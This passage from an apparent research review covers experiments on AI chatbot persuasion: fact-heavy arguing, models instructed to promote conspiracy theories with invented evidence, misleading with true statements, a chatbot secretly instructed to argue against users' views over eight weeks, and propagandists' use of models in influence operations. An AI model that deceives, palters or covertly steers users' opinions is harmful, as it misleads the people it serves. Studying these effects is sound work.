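| Letting a judge model pick the replies of open models | +2.3 | 2.2 percentage points lower |
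| Training open models to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (could be chance) | 4.9 percentage points higher |
| Combining the most persuasive methods | 15.9, against 9.4 on average | 70%, against 84% on average |

The last row understates how many more inaccurate claims people saw from the most persuasive chatbots, because those chatbots also made far more claims. They made 22.5 claims per conversation, nearly seven of them inaccurate, while the average chatbot made 5.6, about one of them inaccurate.

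The evidence suggests that these errors are a by-product rather than a source of the models' persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues told one open model to use made-up information, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. They also found that, among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not more persuasive. Perhaps a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

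If that is the reason, better models might avoid the trade-off. Greater size alone did not guarantee this. In one of the experiments, GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims more than 30% of the time, about 13 percentage points more often than the much older GPT-3.5. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a persuasive chatbot that made almost three times as many claims per message as the average in the levers experiment, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. That is only one model, but it shows that a chatbot can make many claims and still be mostly accurate.

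False claims may not have made the chatbots more persuasive, but they didn't make them much less persuasive either. In the contests with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally strongly linked with persuasion. When participants were asked whether their partner had "lied or made things up", their answers were almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, with a correlation of 0.05. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly linked as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

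These are only correlations, because nobody assigned the persuaders at random to tell the truth or to lie.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid 888 people to take a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and rewarded correct answers. Most of the quiz takers chatted with a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for each successful persuasion. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

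People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the answers right. They got 82% right when Claude argued for the right answer and 55% when it argued for the wrong one. With paid human persuaders, the figures were 78% and 62%, so Claude was better at both informing and misleading people. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, people got 75% right alone, 84% when the model argued for the right answer and 58% when it argued for the wrong one.

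Claude's honest advice corrected a larger share of the wrong answers than its dishonest advice spoiled of the right ones. Honest advice raised accuracy by 12 points, eliminating about two fifths of the errors, since only 30% of answers were wrong to begin with. Dishonest advice lowered accuracy by 15 points, but there were more right answers to spoil, and it spoiled only about a fifth of them.

This advantage probably came from what people already knew. Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions, but the decline was clear only when it argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers remained at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it. Afterwards they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6% before, apparently because they had noticed it was wrong and trusted it less.

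People cannot tell when a chatbot is wrong about a question they know nothing about. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used reasoning questions so hard that a trial group of students got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Participants discussed several of these questions with a chatbot, which always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants quickly learned whether to trust the chatbot. They followed the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time.

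Without that feedback, participants followed the unhelpful chatbot 48% of the time and the helpful one 38% of the time, which Jones and colleagues treat as no difference. In conversations, arguing for the truth was an advantage only with people who were already very confident in their answer.

The results of the two experiments are consistent if people judge a chatbot by the answers they can check. Someone who knows history will notice when a chatbot gets the dates of a war wrong, but may not be able to tell when it misdescribes a vaccine trial.

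### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had GPT-4 argue with people against a conspiracy theory they believed. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Other trials have found reductions too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. That figure comes from the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg of randomised trials on AI and the accuracy of beliefs.

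Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether a chatbot could talk people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and kept only people who rated its likelihood between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, typically for five to ten minutes. In fact-checking, 91% of the theories were rated false. The chatbot's instructions allowed it to invent evidence, except where noted in the table.

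| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
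| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, with or without OpenAI's safeguards. Unlike the other newer models, GPT-5.2 usually argued against it, so belief in the theory fell by 14 points even among the people the model was supposed to convince.

Costello and colleagues report the first drop in the table as 1.06 standard deviations, more than twice the Observatory's average. But they had excluded everyone with a firm view, so the answers varied little, with a standard deviation of about 11 points. With the 25-point standard deviation from the tram example, the same drop would be 0.48 standard deviations.

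With the first version of GPT-4o, large changes in belief were more common when the model argued for the truth, a difference that the averages don't show. When it argued against the theory, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Promoting a theory mostly convinced people that there might be some truth to it, while arguing against it led some to give it up entirely.

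#### Misleading people with true statements

Telling GPT-4o to stick to accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. Part of the drop came from conversations in which it set out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory. In the 85% of conversations where it did promote the theory, its effect was still 64% of the standard model's, even though few of its claims were false.

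A language model could talk people into false beliefs by paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements. For example, a chatbot could promote the theory that aircraft spray the public with chemicals by mentioning that the American navy released bacteria over San Francisco in 1950 and that aircraft leave white trails, while leaving out that the trails are condensed water. A fact-checker who goes through the message claim by claim will find nothing to correct, so the accuracy scores in all these experiments don't measure this kind of deception.

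The comparison between the newer models also suggests that a model doesn't need to make things up to persuade people. Claude told about half as many falsehoods as Gemini or Grok but raised belief at least as much. But the models differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with GPT-4o.

#### Correction and sharing

For ethical reasons, after a chatbot had tried to convince participants of a conspiracy theory, they all learned that it might have lied and talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this correction lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft rose from 49% to 99%, then fell to 10% after the correction.

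The correction was made under ideal conditions. It came within minutes, from a chatbot that had access to the whole earlier conversation, and after a warning that the first chatbot had probably made things up. Someone who has talked to a propagandist's chatbot would rarely get such a correction. The correction also makes it impossible to say how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it. The two-month result from 2024 concerns people whom a chatbot talked out of a conspiracy theory, and nobody has measured how long the effect lasts when a chatbot talks people into one.

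False beliefs also spread less readily than the averages suggest. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by only about 9 points, which could be due to chance. People may be more careful about supporting a theory in public than about half believing it in private. However, the posts were hypothetical, and a propagandist can seek to influence votes without getting voters to post anything.

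It is unclear whether lying damages a chatbot's reputation. In the first two experiments, people thought the chatbot's arguments were stronger and more informative when it promoted the theory. In an analysis of all four experiments, however, chatbots that argued against the theory received higher ratings.

### Do persuasive models leave people better informed?

Some researchers find the experiments on AI persuasion reassuring. In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford points out that facts worked better than psychological techniques in the levers experiment. On this view, models change minds the way a well-informed friend does, and it is reasonable to change your mind in response to evidence. Stafford adds that books full of lies have existed for centuries without giving their writers power over everyone, and expects people to stop trusting models that turn out to be unreliable.

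There is good evidence that chatbots can make people's beliefs more accurate when nobody is trying to mislead. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) ran trials with 2,858 people for *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*. Talking to a chatbot strengthened people's belief in true political statements and weakened their belief in misinformation as much as searching the internet did.

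Even a chatbot built to persuade might leave people better informed than the material it replaces. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the fair comparison is with whatever people would have seen otherwise, and ordinary political advertising is full of spin and selective facts. A voter who talks to a chatbot that is right four times out of five may learn more than one who watches an attack advertisement. The results for chatbots are mixed when they are compared with material written by scientific organisations. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise found that some of their models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate.

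Stafford's argument is weakest in its use of the word "evidence". The experiments counted checkable claims, but participants mostly responded to statements that looked like facts without checking them. Stafford's prediction that liars will lose their audience also depends on people discovering the lies, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people discovered them only when someone told them the right answers.

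The optimistic reading holds only if models refuse to mislead people even when instructed to, as GPT-5.2 mostly did, or if people soon learn from a source they trust what was false. What the models say must also be more accurate than the information it replaces, counting misleading omissions as inaccuracies.

The pessimistic reading holds only if an operator can get a model that will argue for falsehoods, the audience cannot check its claims, and the false beliefs last when nobody corrects them. The experiments met the first two conditions, but the third remains untested. A propagandist can create much of the pessimistic case by choosing the model and writing its instructions, while a person who asks an ordinary chatbot an honest question is closer to the optimistic case.

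## How much of the effect survives outside a paid survey?

Velez and colleagues gave people a chatbot for eight weeks of everyday use that secretly argued against one of their views. It changed that view about a tenth as much as a single open attempt at persuasion in a survey. In nearly all the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it, and most experiments measured the result within minutes. A propagandist first has to get people to talk, and those people usually have to stay persuaded until they vote or otherwise act on what they now believe.

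### Eight weeks of secret arguments

The experiment tested whether a company could steer its users' opinions by quietly changing its chatbot's instructions. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. This was too obvious to miss, and Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a subtler attempt would achieve.

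Researchers built an app much like ChatGPT. The app ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers emailed invitations to nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 people enrolled. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the app, and those who already used another chatbot could transfer their preferences from it.

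The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. For 1,422, the chatbot now had secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Another 1,106 kept the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also kept it, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation, inside a survey, with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

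The secret instructions let the chatbot bring up basic income only when a conversation already touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or automation, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. A second model checked whether each mention sounded natural. If a closing paragraph seemed forced, the app deleted it before the user saw it. Every participant earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any topic.

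Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be an easy topic. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have backed similar ideas, and it relates to everyday worries about work and money. Even so, the secret arguments achieved very little:

| Measure | Eight weeks of secret arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
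| Shift in standard deviations (95% interval) | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Shift on a scale from 1 to 5 | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in an imaginary vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, in percentage points (95% interval) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The secret arguments had a barely detectable effect. Velez and colleagues call it statistically significant because they had planned a one-sided test, which can detect only a shift in the intended direction. The usual two-sided interval just touches zero, and the effect on the imaginary vote could easily be zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks also found no clear effect and no sign of one building.

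### Why so little got through

The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the conversations, so it seldom had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the secret persuasion group had come across the subject. The researchers then changed the app for all three groups, adding an economics story to its daily news digest and suggesting economic topics on its home page. The share who had come across basic income rose to 60%, which would otherwise have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

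Most other political topics would have offered even fewer openings. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the app, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%. Only 0.74% concerned the American midterm elections, although the vote was a few months away. Politics seems to be similarly rare in conversations with commercial chatbots. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%.

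But rarity explains only part of the weak result. The 0.034 is an intent-to-treat effect, so it averages in everyone whom the arguments never reached. To estimate the effect on the people they did reach, Velez and colleagues divided it by the share reached:

effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The reported figure is 0.068 because it was calculated from unrounded numbers. The 0.51 comes from comparing the groups. The secret instructions raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side at least once. This is less than 60%, partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. The division also rests on the assumptions that the instructions changed people's views only through these arguments and that they never kept anyone from hearing one.

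Even the people who heard the arguments moved less than a fifth as far as those who had one open conversation. Reach explains roughly a factor of two of the tenfold gap between the two methods, and everything else explains the remaining factor of five.

Brevity probably explains a large part of that factor of five. In a typical conversation with a secret argument, the sentences about basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If chatbots persuade mainly by supplying many claims, as the contests with human persuaders suggest, a passing remark is too short to include many.

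Some of the effect may also have worn off before the final survey. Among people who had talked about a suitable subject in the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. Among those who had done so in the previous week, it was 0.087. These estimates are less reliable because the participants' own behaviour determined who was included.

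Hearing the arguments more often did not seem to persuade users more. Velez and colleagues used conversations from the first four weeks to predict which users would give the chatbot the most openings to make its arguments. The third of users with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, but the first group's views shifted no more than the second's. The groups differed by only about one short conversation, so this is a weak test of repetition and provides little evidence about a chatbot that returns to the same subject every day.

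#### What the users noticed

People in the secret persuasion group rated the app as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). The attempt to persuade was far more obvious in the open conversation, where people rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn.

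Velez and colleagues conclude that secret persuasion has a commercial cost, since a company that pushed harder would be easier to catch and would annoy more users. In their experiment, however, it put users off only slightly. People in the secret persuasion group trusted the app as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. The only sign that any of them might have left is what they said about future use.

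#### How far the result carries over

In some ways the experiment made secret persuasion easier than it would be in practice. The researchers paid people to keep using the app, nudged them towards economics, and picked a subject on which people hold their opinions loosely. They expect smaller effects on divisive issues or in a prominent election.

The effect could also be larger outside the study. A determined company could do more than add a paragraph of instructions. It could use post-training to make the model more persuasive, or feed it biased sources. It could also slant answers on many subjects instead of one, although outsiders who compared its answers over time would then have more chances to notice. Real users may have relied on a chatbot for years rather than weeks. The participants also knew they might see persuasive information, which may have put them on their guard.

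Paid surveys can also mislead about who is easy to persuade. In a trial on Prolific before the launch, one conversation about basic income moved people by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude, well above the 0.36 among the voters who used the app. People who take surveys for money may engage more, though the trial may also have differed in other ways. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* similarly reports that Prolific participants were more willing to engage with a chatbot than people who came to it through advertisements on Meta's social networks.

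### How long does the effect last?

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the people who had talked with AI, debaters or canvassers about British policy proposals five to ten months earlier (closer to ten for most). Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), about 14% of the original effect. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The AI's lead over them had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5.

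Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, so it deserves somewhat less weight than their main results. But it helps to answer an old objection to persuasion experiments, that participants only tell researchers what they seem to want to hear, because answers given out of politeness would be unlikely to last ten months. The AI's long, fast messages might also have left people too little time to think. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, but the AI's effect faded no faster than the human persuaders' did.

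Shorter follow-ups give an idea of how quickly opinions drift back:

| Subject of the conversation | Time since the first measurement | Share of the chatbot's effect that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 58% |
| College fees and benefits for illegal immigrants | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Social media and mental health | 8 weeks | 35% |
| Social media and mental health | About 9 weeks | 16% (could be zero) |
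| British policy proposals | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The figures on social media come from a trial that Velez and colleagues ran on their app before the main experiment. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot, which secretly argued to half of them that social media is good for mental health and gave the other half a balanced account. The secret arguments moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times as much as the later arguments about basic income. This suggests that a chatbot can persuade people while hiding its purpose, once they are discussing the relevant subject. The shares in the table have wide margins of error, and the apparent drop from 35% to 16% in about a week is probably mostly noise.

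The row on immigrants comes from the first experiment in *A Framework*, which compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher. The video's effect faded at almost exactly the same rate as the chatbot's, with 56% left after five weeks, so people don't seem to abandon a view sooner because they got it from a chatbot.

Some effects last longer. When conversations with GPT-4 led people to stop believing conspiracy theories, the change was still there two months later. Perhaps people have little reason to return to a theory once they have learned why it is wrong, but keep hearing the other side after they form a new opinion on taxes.

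Fading matters less to a propagandist who can choose when to reach people. A campaign that reaches people a few days before an election needs its effect to last only until they vote. Repeating the conversation might also refresh the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion matters little to a campaigner if nobody acts on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults that measured what people did after talking to a chatbot for about seven minutes. The chatbot asked them to sign a real petition, for example against the risk of nuclear war or for protecting trees. To sign, they had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition, and the researchers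 counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, the conversation made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than a chat about something neutral did. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, the increase was 19.7 points. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation more from a bonus they had just earned, but only by about 8 pence on average.

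The effect was weaker on more tedious work. Participants could raise extra money for the organisation by clicking on the screen up to 100 times, at 3 pence a click. Those who had talked to a persuasive chatbot made only 2.3 more clicks. When the researchers left out the petition on child poverty, even that difference could have been due to chance. Signing a petition is a real political act, but it is easy, and participants did it right after the conversation, in a session they were already being paid for.

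#### Changing minds and getting people to act

The chatbots that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions tested in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasive strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

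These correlations are weak evidence on their own. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight points the range is wider. The strategies also differed little in how many signatures they produced, which makes any relationship harder to find.

Giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their opinion but the worst for getting them to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Helping them plan exactly when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and a chatbot that could choose freely among all the strategies raised it by 23.7.

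Part of the explanation may be that the two effects occurred in different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A chatbot can therefore help a campaign by getting sympathisers to act, even if it changes no one's mind. Most rankings of models in the research so far are based on how far the models shift opinions, so they may be a poor guide to which models would raise the most money or bring out the most voters.

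#### Raising money against professionals

In their charity contest, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm as before. They chose Save the Children because the firm had already raised more than £800,000 for it. Each of the 2,888 participants had a text conversation of about ten minutes and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus.

People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more than a control group, and those who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more. Claude got more people to donate, and those who donated gave more. As in the contests over opinions, everyone was typing, so canvassers might do better on a doorstep.

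About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on this second decision. The difference between them, 1.4 pence in Claude's favour, could easily be due to chance (95% interval −2.2 to 5.0).

Fading protects people from lasting changes in their opinions, but it hardly matters when a persuader needs them to act only once, straight away. A charity keeps the first donation even if the donor later changes their mind, and a signature stays on the petition.

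### Multiplying reach, effect and persistence

Reach times effect gives only a campaign's immediate result. Its lasting result also depends on how much of the change survives:

lasting change = people targeted × share reached × effect × share that lasts

Here is an illustrative example, not a forecast. Suppose a campaign invites a million people to chat about basic income and 1% of them do so. If the conversation raises support by 21 percentage points and 14% of the change lasts, the result is

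1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.21 × 0.14 ≈ 294

or about 300 more supporters than there would otherwise have been. Just after the conversations, the figure would be 2,100.

The inputs come from different studies. The 21 points come from the open conversations that Velez and colleagues held with American voters about basic income. The 14% comes from the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, which covered other issues in Britain and measured average movement along a scale, not the share of people in favour. The two measures can fade at different rates. In *A Framework*, 57% of the shift along a scale remained after five weeks, but the increase in the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants fell from about 13 percentage points to about 5, so less than 40% of it remained.

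The 1% is an assumption, but it has some evidence behind it. *A Framework* reports the results of an advertisement on Meta's networks that offered people a dollar to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages.

Reach is the factor with the most room to grow. The effect can't increase tenfold from 21 points, but a campaign might raise the share of people who talk to the model from 1% to 10%, which would bring the lasting total to nearly 3,000. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly point out that, in digital media generally, the number of people who see a message varies far more than how persuasive it is.

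A popular chatbot's users are already talking to it, so the company that runs it doesn't need anyone to accept an invitation. The secret arguments moved the imaginary vote on basic income by 1 percentage point, including the people they never reached. Among a million users, that would be 10,000 people at the end of the eight weeks, almost five times the 2,100 in the example with open conversations. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true number could be anywhere from zero to 37,000. But secret arguments could have the larger total effect even though they look ten times weaker per person.

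Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if every campaign and intelligence agency really had superhuman persuasion, its effects ought to be visible by now, and concludes that success in studies does not carry over outside them. The lack of visible effects is good evidence against huge effects, but modest ones could be common without anyone noticing. A change of 300 people in a million is only 0.03 percentage points, far too small for any opinion poll to detect.

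### How chatbots compare with ordinary campaigning

Ordinary political advertising does not persuade many people either. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context, Message*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)* gives corrected average effects of 0.056 scale points on how favourably people saw a candidate and 0.7 percentage points on how they would vote, though the effect on votes could be due to chance. Eight weeks of secret arguments about basic income had similar effects, of 0.05 scale points and 1 percentage point.

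The estimates in *A Framework* of $100 per persuaded voter for advertising and $48 to $74 for chatbots depend heavily on how much of a survey effect survives outside the survey. The figure for advertising starts from a price of 5 cents for showing one person a YouTube advertisement that they cannot skip. In the researchers' survey, a persuasive video still had an effect of about 5 percentage points a month later. They assumed that only 1% of this would survive in the real world, where people look away or leave the room:

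$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

The $48 and $74 estimates for chatbots are based on the assumption that the whole 5-point effect would survive outside a paid survey. A conversation cost $2.39 with participants recruited on Prolific and $3.68 with unpaid participants recruited through paid advertising on Meta's networks. Dividing these costs by 0.05 gives the two estimates.

The chatbot's advantage depends on this unequal treatment. The 1% was the lowest answer from 12 experts whom the researchers had asked how much of a survey effect would survive in a real campaign. The researchers chose it because campaigns have often had tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The median answer was 14%. (This has nothing to do with the 14% that was left after several months in the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues.) With the median answer, advertising costs

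$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

per persuaded voter, which makes it far cheaper than the chatbot, even before any discount for how chatbots perform outside a survey.

Newer models narrow this gap but don't close it. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues in August 2025, chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of a campaign video on one issue and 2.3 times on another. If their lasting effect grew in proportion, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $21 and $49.

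Both methods can also reach only a limited number of people. The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and win 21,000 votes, even under the 1% assumption. Talking to every active Prolific user in the United States would win about 5,500. Showing the paid invitation to 130 million American adults on Meta's networks might win 57,000, though these figures may be generous, since people respond better to invitations from a university than to most others.

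Almost all of the chatbot's cost comes from finding people willing to talk to it. Running the model cost about 5 cents per conversation. If people came to the chatbot on their own, and the effect were as large and lasting as in the survey, persuading one voter would cost about $1.

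## What have propagandists achieved with language models?

Propagandists use language models to publish more material, in more languages and with fewer staff. But most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached few real people. The exceptions usually relied on a radio station, news outlet or politician that already had an audience. Outside surveys have found very little evidence that AI has helped propagandists change anyone's mind.

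### What models do in an influence operation

Much of what propagandists do with language models is the ordinary work of a small newsroom or advertising agency. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers nine influence operations that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency, Claude rewrote real news for about 70 invented local news sites. It sometimes wrote versions of the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, and the network's politics changed depending on who was paying. Three Iranian state propaganda bodies used Claude to turn government bulletins into posts in six languages, and planned to work in 20.

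Propagandists also use models to write as invented people. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Communist Party. The operators then used it to write an article reporting that the game had met a widespread backlash. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. Candid.Technology reports that an operation for hire, which Anthropic stopped in 2025, also used Claude to decide when fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts.

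Propagandists first plan their campaigns and choose their audiences. One platform, which Anthropic linked to a technology company in Istanbul, combined census data with millions of voter records to exploit feelings about race, religion and royalty in each of Malaysia's 222 constituencies.

Propagandists also use language models for office work. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic had Claude recommend which staff to fire and draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia. The Russians behind the fake research centre in Latin America mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that this shortcut helped get them caught.

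Nearly all of these uses save labour. The experiments found models most persuasive in live conversation, but the disclosed cases rarely involve it. In one exception, an operation aligned with an exiled Iranian opposition movement cloned an activist's account and held live conversations with the activist's contacts inside Iran.

### A propaganda site before and after it adopted AI

The closest measurement of what AI adds to a real operation concerns DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and published under invented journalists' names. It belonged to a Russian operation that the BBC and Clemson University exposed in December 2023. The operation used the site to launder invented stories, such as claims about Ukrainian corruption, which look more believable on what seems to be an ordinary news site. To keep up that appearance, the site needed a steady supply of other news.

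At first the operators copied that news almost word for word, largely from the Russian state broadcaster RT and The Gateway Pundit, a hyperpartisan American site. On September 20, 2023, they switched to using a language model to rewrite articles, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. They revealed this the same day by publishing an article with a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Other leaked notes mention instructions to be cynical about NATO or to favour Republicans. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) documents leaked instructions in another campaign, whose articles also stood out for vague wording, thin sourcing and opinion in place of reporting.

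*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared 22,889 articles that DC Weekly published before and after its switch to AI, between April and November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The baseline excludes the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down, because including them would have exaggerated the gain. AI probably saved time on choosing stories as well as writing them, since some leaked notes contain scores for how important a story was.

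To measure breadth, Wack and colleagues had a statistical model find 28 topics in the articles and estimate the share *pᵢ* of each article that belonged to topic *i*. They then calculated each article's entropy:

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as the article covers more topics. The average across articles rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which Wack and colleagues interpret as a wider range of content. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average measures how mixed the individual articles are. A site with one article only about football, one only about taxes and one only about floods would score zero. The change in sources is stronger evidence of a wider range. The model could translate Russian articles and add the desired slant to mainstream ones, so the operators no longer depended on a few English-language sites that already shared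 their views. The site also wrote more about guns and crime, even after adjustment for its coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The rewritten articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones. Wack and colleagues tested ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period on 880 American adults. Articles from both periods increased agreement with their main claim, and the small difference between the periods could be due to chance. Ratings of the site's credibility differed by about 1 point on a scale from 0 to 100. This was a demanding comparison for GPT-3, because the earlier articles were copied from human writers at partisan outlets.

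The study did not measure readership, so we can't tell from it whether more articles brought more influence. The stories that spread were about a dozen carefully crafted fabrications. One falsely claimed that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. The thousands of rewritten articles probably served as a backdrop for these stories.

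Other things may have changed at DC Weekly that September. Wack told Dolan (2025), in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility*, that the results from this campaign do not carry over to others. The operation recovered easily from its exposure, and within months several near-identical sites had appeared, posing as news outlets from other American cities.

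### How many people did the exposed operations reach?

OpenAI and Anthropic rate operations on the Breakout Scale, from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It runs from 1, for content that stays within one community on one platform, to 6, for content that provokes a policy response or calls for violence. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above 1 or 2. The two from October 2026 were exceptions. The fake Russian-run think tank that OpenAI described in August, in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), had a more typical result.

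| Operation | Disclosed by | Known reach | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian fake research centre and forgeries, Latin America | OpenAI, October 2026 | Official denials, and a reaction from a member of the European Parliament | 5 |
| Iranian invented journalists | OpenAI, October 2026 | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen small and medium outlets, often with few comments | 4 |
| Russian-run radio content, Central African Republic | Anthropic, September 2026 | Daily FM broadcasts, Telegram channels and local news outlets | 4 |
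| Russian-run fake think tank | OpenAI, August 2026 | Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, few views elsewhere | Low 3 |
| One person's fake news videos, Bangladesh | Anthropic, September 2026 | Several channels on three platforms, no sign of a wider audience | 3 |
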